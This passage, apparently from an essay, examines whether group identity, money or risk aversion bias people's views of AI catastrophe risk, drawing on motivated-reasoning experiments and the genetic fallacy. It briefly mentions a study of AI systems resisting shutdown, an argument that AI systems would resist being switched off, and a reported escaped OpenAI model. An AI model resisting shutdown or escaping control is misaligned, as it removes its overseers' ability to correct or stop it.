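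To separate the two, Kahan cites an experiment that changed what the evidence meant for people's values. Some participants read about geoengineering, technological fixes for global warming that might make limits on emissions unnecessary. People who favored free markets then rated the evidence for warming as much stronger. People who distrusted markets found it less convincing than others like them who had read about the need for stricter limits. Random assignment should have made initial beliefs about warming alike in both conditions, so those beliefs can't explain the change. The texts could still have altered something else, such as how trustworthy climate scientists seemed.

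The same design would work for AI, with both dismissive and concerned people. Among dismissive people who dislike regulation, some could read that private firms might prevent a catastrophe with a technical fix, and others that only a government ban would. Among concerned people who distrust AI companies, some could read that the remedy would break up those companies, and others that it would give them a monopoly. Everyone would then rate the same study of AI systems resisting shutdown. If the ratings depended on the remedy, identity or values would be affecting how people judged the evidence.

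Another approach is to collect judgments before people know which side the evidence favors. In four studies with 4,010 participants, *Of preferences and priors* compares ratings of politically relevant research from people who knew its results and people who didn't, using the blind ratings as an impartial benchmark. The researchers also modeled people's preferences and prior beliefs separately, because a surprising result is a fair reason to look harder at a study's methods.

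Researchers can also change the motive directly by paying for accuracy. In an experiment with 921 Americans reported in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, people offered money for correct answers were slightly better at telling true news from false. Nobody can offer a similar reward for estimates of extinction, because the right answer is unknown. Researchers could offer one for nearer-term questions that the two camps answer differently, such as whether by 2030 testers will find an AI that can copy itself.

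Experiments can also test whether money biases beliefs, as in the claim that AI researchers doubt the danger because their careers depend on AI. *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial* (Stoetzer and Zimmermann, 2024) tested a small version of this idea on climate change. About 800 Americans could take $20 that would otherwise have gone to fighting climate change. A similar group could only choose how to split the money between two climate charities. Both groups then estimated how many of 100 climate scientists doubt that humans are the main cause of warming, and earned more for accurate estimates.

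If people excuse selfish behavior by doubting the science, the first group should have guessed higher. They guessed 33 on average, against 36 in the second group, a difference that could be due to chance. About 41% of the first group had taken the money, so many had something to excuse. But $20 is a tiny stake compared with a career, so the result doesn't rule out self-interested beliefs among AI researchers who might lose their jobs if the public became alarmed, or among safety researchers, whose salaries depend on people taking the danger seriously.

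Researchers also disagree about whether clever people are better at defending their side. Kahan et al. (2017) gave people data to interpret. When the data were supposedly about a ban on guns, answers split along political lines, and the split was wider among people who were better with numbers. In *At the Intersection of Moral Psychology and Belief Formation*, Tappin (2018) reviewed his own studies of this question and concluded that people's political identities may bias their beliefs, but that the evidence was "relatively undiagnostic." He thought the same of the evidence on whether sophistication makes the bias worse.

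Researchers on both sides of this dispute test both liberals and conservatives. Kahan (2013) found that conservatives did no better or worse than liberals on a test of reflective thinking, and that motivated reasoning was not unique to either group. Ditto et al. (2019, *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*) explain that their meta-analysis included only studies with both liberal and conservative participants. By the same standard, a study of views on AI risk would need to test both people who are concerned about it and people who dismiss it.

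### When a belief's origin counts against it

Even if a good experiment showed that group loyalty partly causes someone's view of AI, the view might still be correct. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how public debate handles risk, quotes a Washington Post article that described AI risk as derived from "thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture." Even if that history is accurate, people at the fringes can be right, and a thought experiment should be judged by whether its steps hold.

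The origin of a belief does matter when it has nothing to do with whether the belief is true. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is right when the temperature is 20 degrees, but anyone who learns that it is stuck should stop relying on it. In the same way, if a man would worry about AI catastrophe whether or not it was likely, his worry is no evidence of danger. The likelihood ratio is 1, so his worry leaves the odds of catastrophe unchanged.

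Showing that a belief came from an unreliable source removes one reason to hold it but doesn't support the opposite belief, just as learning that a thermometer is stuck doesn't show that the day is cold. If every worried person had picked up the worry from a subculture, the number of worried people would not be evidence about the risk, and its probability would depend on the remaining evidence. Likewise, if everyone who dismissed the risk were following a president who called it a hoax, that wouldn't show that the danger is real.

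A suspect origin also doesn't undermine a belief that has since gained other support. Someone might join effective altruism to make friends, hear the argument that very different AI systems would all resist being switched off, and check it step by step. The friendships explain how she came across the argument, but whether her belief is justified now depends on whether the argument is sound. Her group may still have shown her many more arguments for AI risk than against it, so she has reason to look for the ones she missed. Someone who dismisses the risk and whose friends all work at AI companies has the same reason to look for arguments on the other side.

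A trait that predicts a belief can also indicate that the person has relevant evidence. People who work in AI, for instance, have a financial interest in it, but they also see in detail how it fails. Their job is a reason to doubt their belief about AI risk only if there is further reason to think the financial interest produced it.

A correlation also describes differences between people and leaves out whatever they share. In 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives reported concern about AI ending humanity. Suppose party cues caused that whole gap. If conservatives show what people would think without cues, then cues account for 17 of every 61 concerned liberals, or 28%. If liberals show it, cues account for 17 of every 56 conservatives who didn't report concern, or 30%. In either case, about seven in ten of those respondents would have given the same answer without cues.

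### Concern and probability

Some traits can change how concerned a person is without causing any error about the size of the risk. Suppose two neighbors agree that a house like theirs has a 1 in 500 chance of burning down this year. Each house is worth $300,000, so the average loss is $600. Insurance costs $900. One neighbor pays the extra $300 to avoid the risk of ruin, and the other doesn't.

If two people both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2%, the more risk-averse one will be more concerned and more willing to accept, for example, slower progress in medicine in exchange for safety. Risk aversion is a preference about outcomes, so it justifies her greater concern, but it wouldn't justify raising her estimate from 2% to 10%, because disliking a danger doesn't make it more likely. Someone who thinks plane crashes are common because they are afraid of flying has made that mistake.

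A correlation between risk aversion and concern about AI doesn't show that concerned people are irrational, but a correlation between risk aversion and probability estimates would need explaining. Even that might not be a sign of bias, since cautious people may read more about dangers and so know more about them. Likewise, an investor who enjoys risk may reasonably feel calm about a 2% chance that worries others, but enjoying risk is no reason to call the chance zero. Unlike someone who goes without insurance, he would also be accepting the risk on behalf of everyone else.

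### Applying the argument to both camps

The Cultural Cognition Project criticizes commentators who blame motivated reasoning for the other side's errors without asking whether it also affects their own beliefs. Andreessen does this to people who fear AI catastrophe in his essay, and Trippenbach and colleagues do it in the other direction.

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the public's weak response to warnings of extinction partly to psychology. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle with dangers outside their own experience. By contrast, the researchers describe the risks themselves as "borne out through logical analysis." They suggest that members of the AI safety community are unusual in their ability to face messages about mortality, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond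 to warnings about AI.

The paper also describes a mechanism that could inflate concern, the availability heuristic, by which people judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind. The researchers apply it to news of suicides linked to chatbots, but it also applies to films about machines taking over. When Engagious told its second-round groups about the escaped OpenAI model, participants began citing *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Their alarm may have come partly from the films and partly from the incident. An experiment could separate the two by describing the incident to everyone and mentioning the films to only half.
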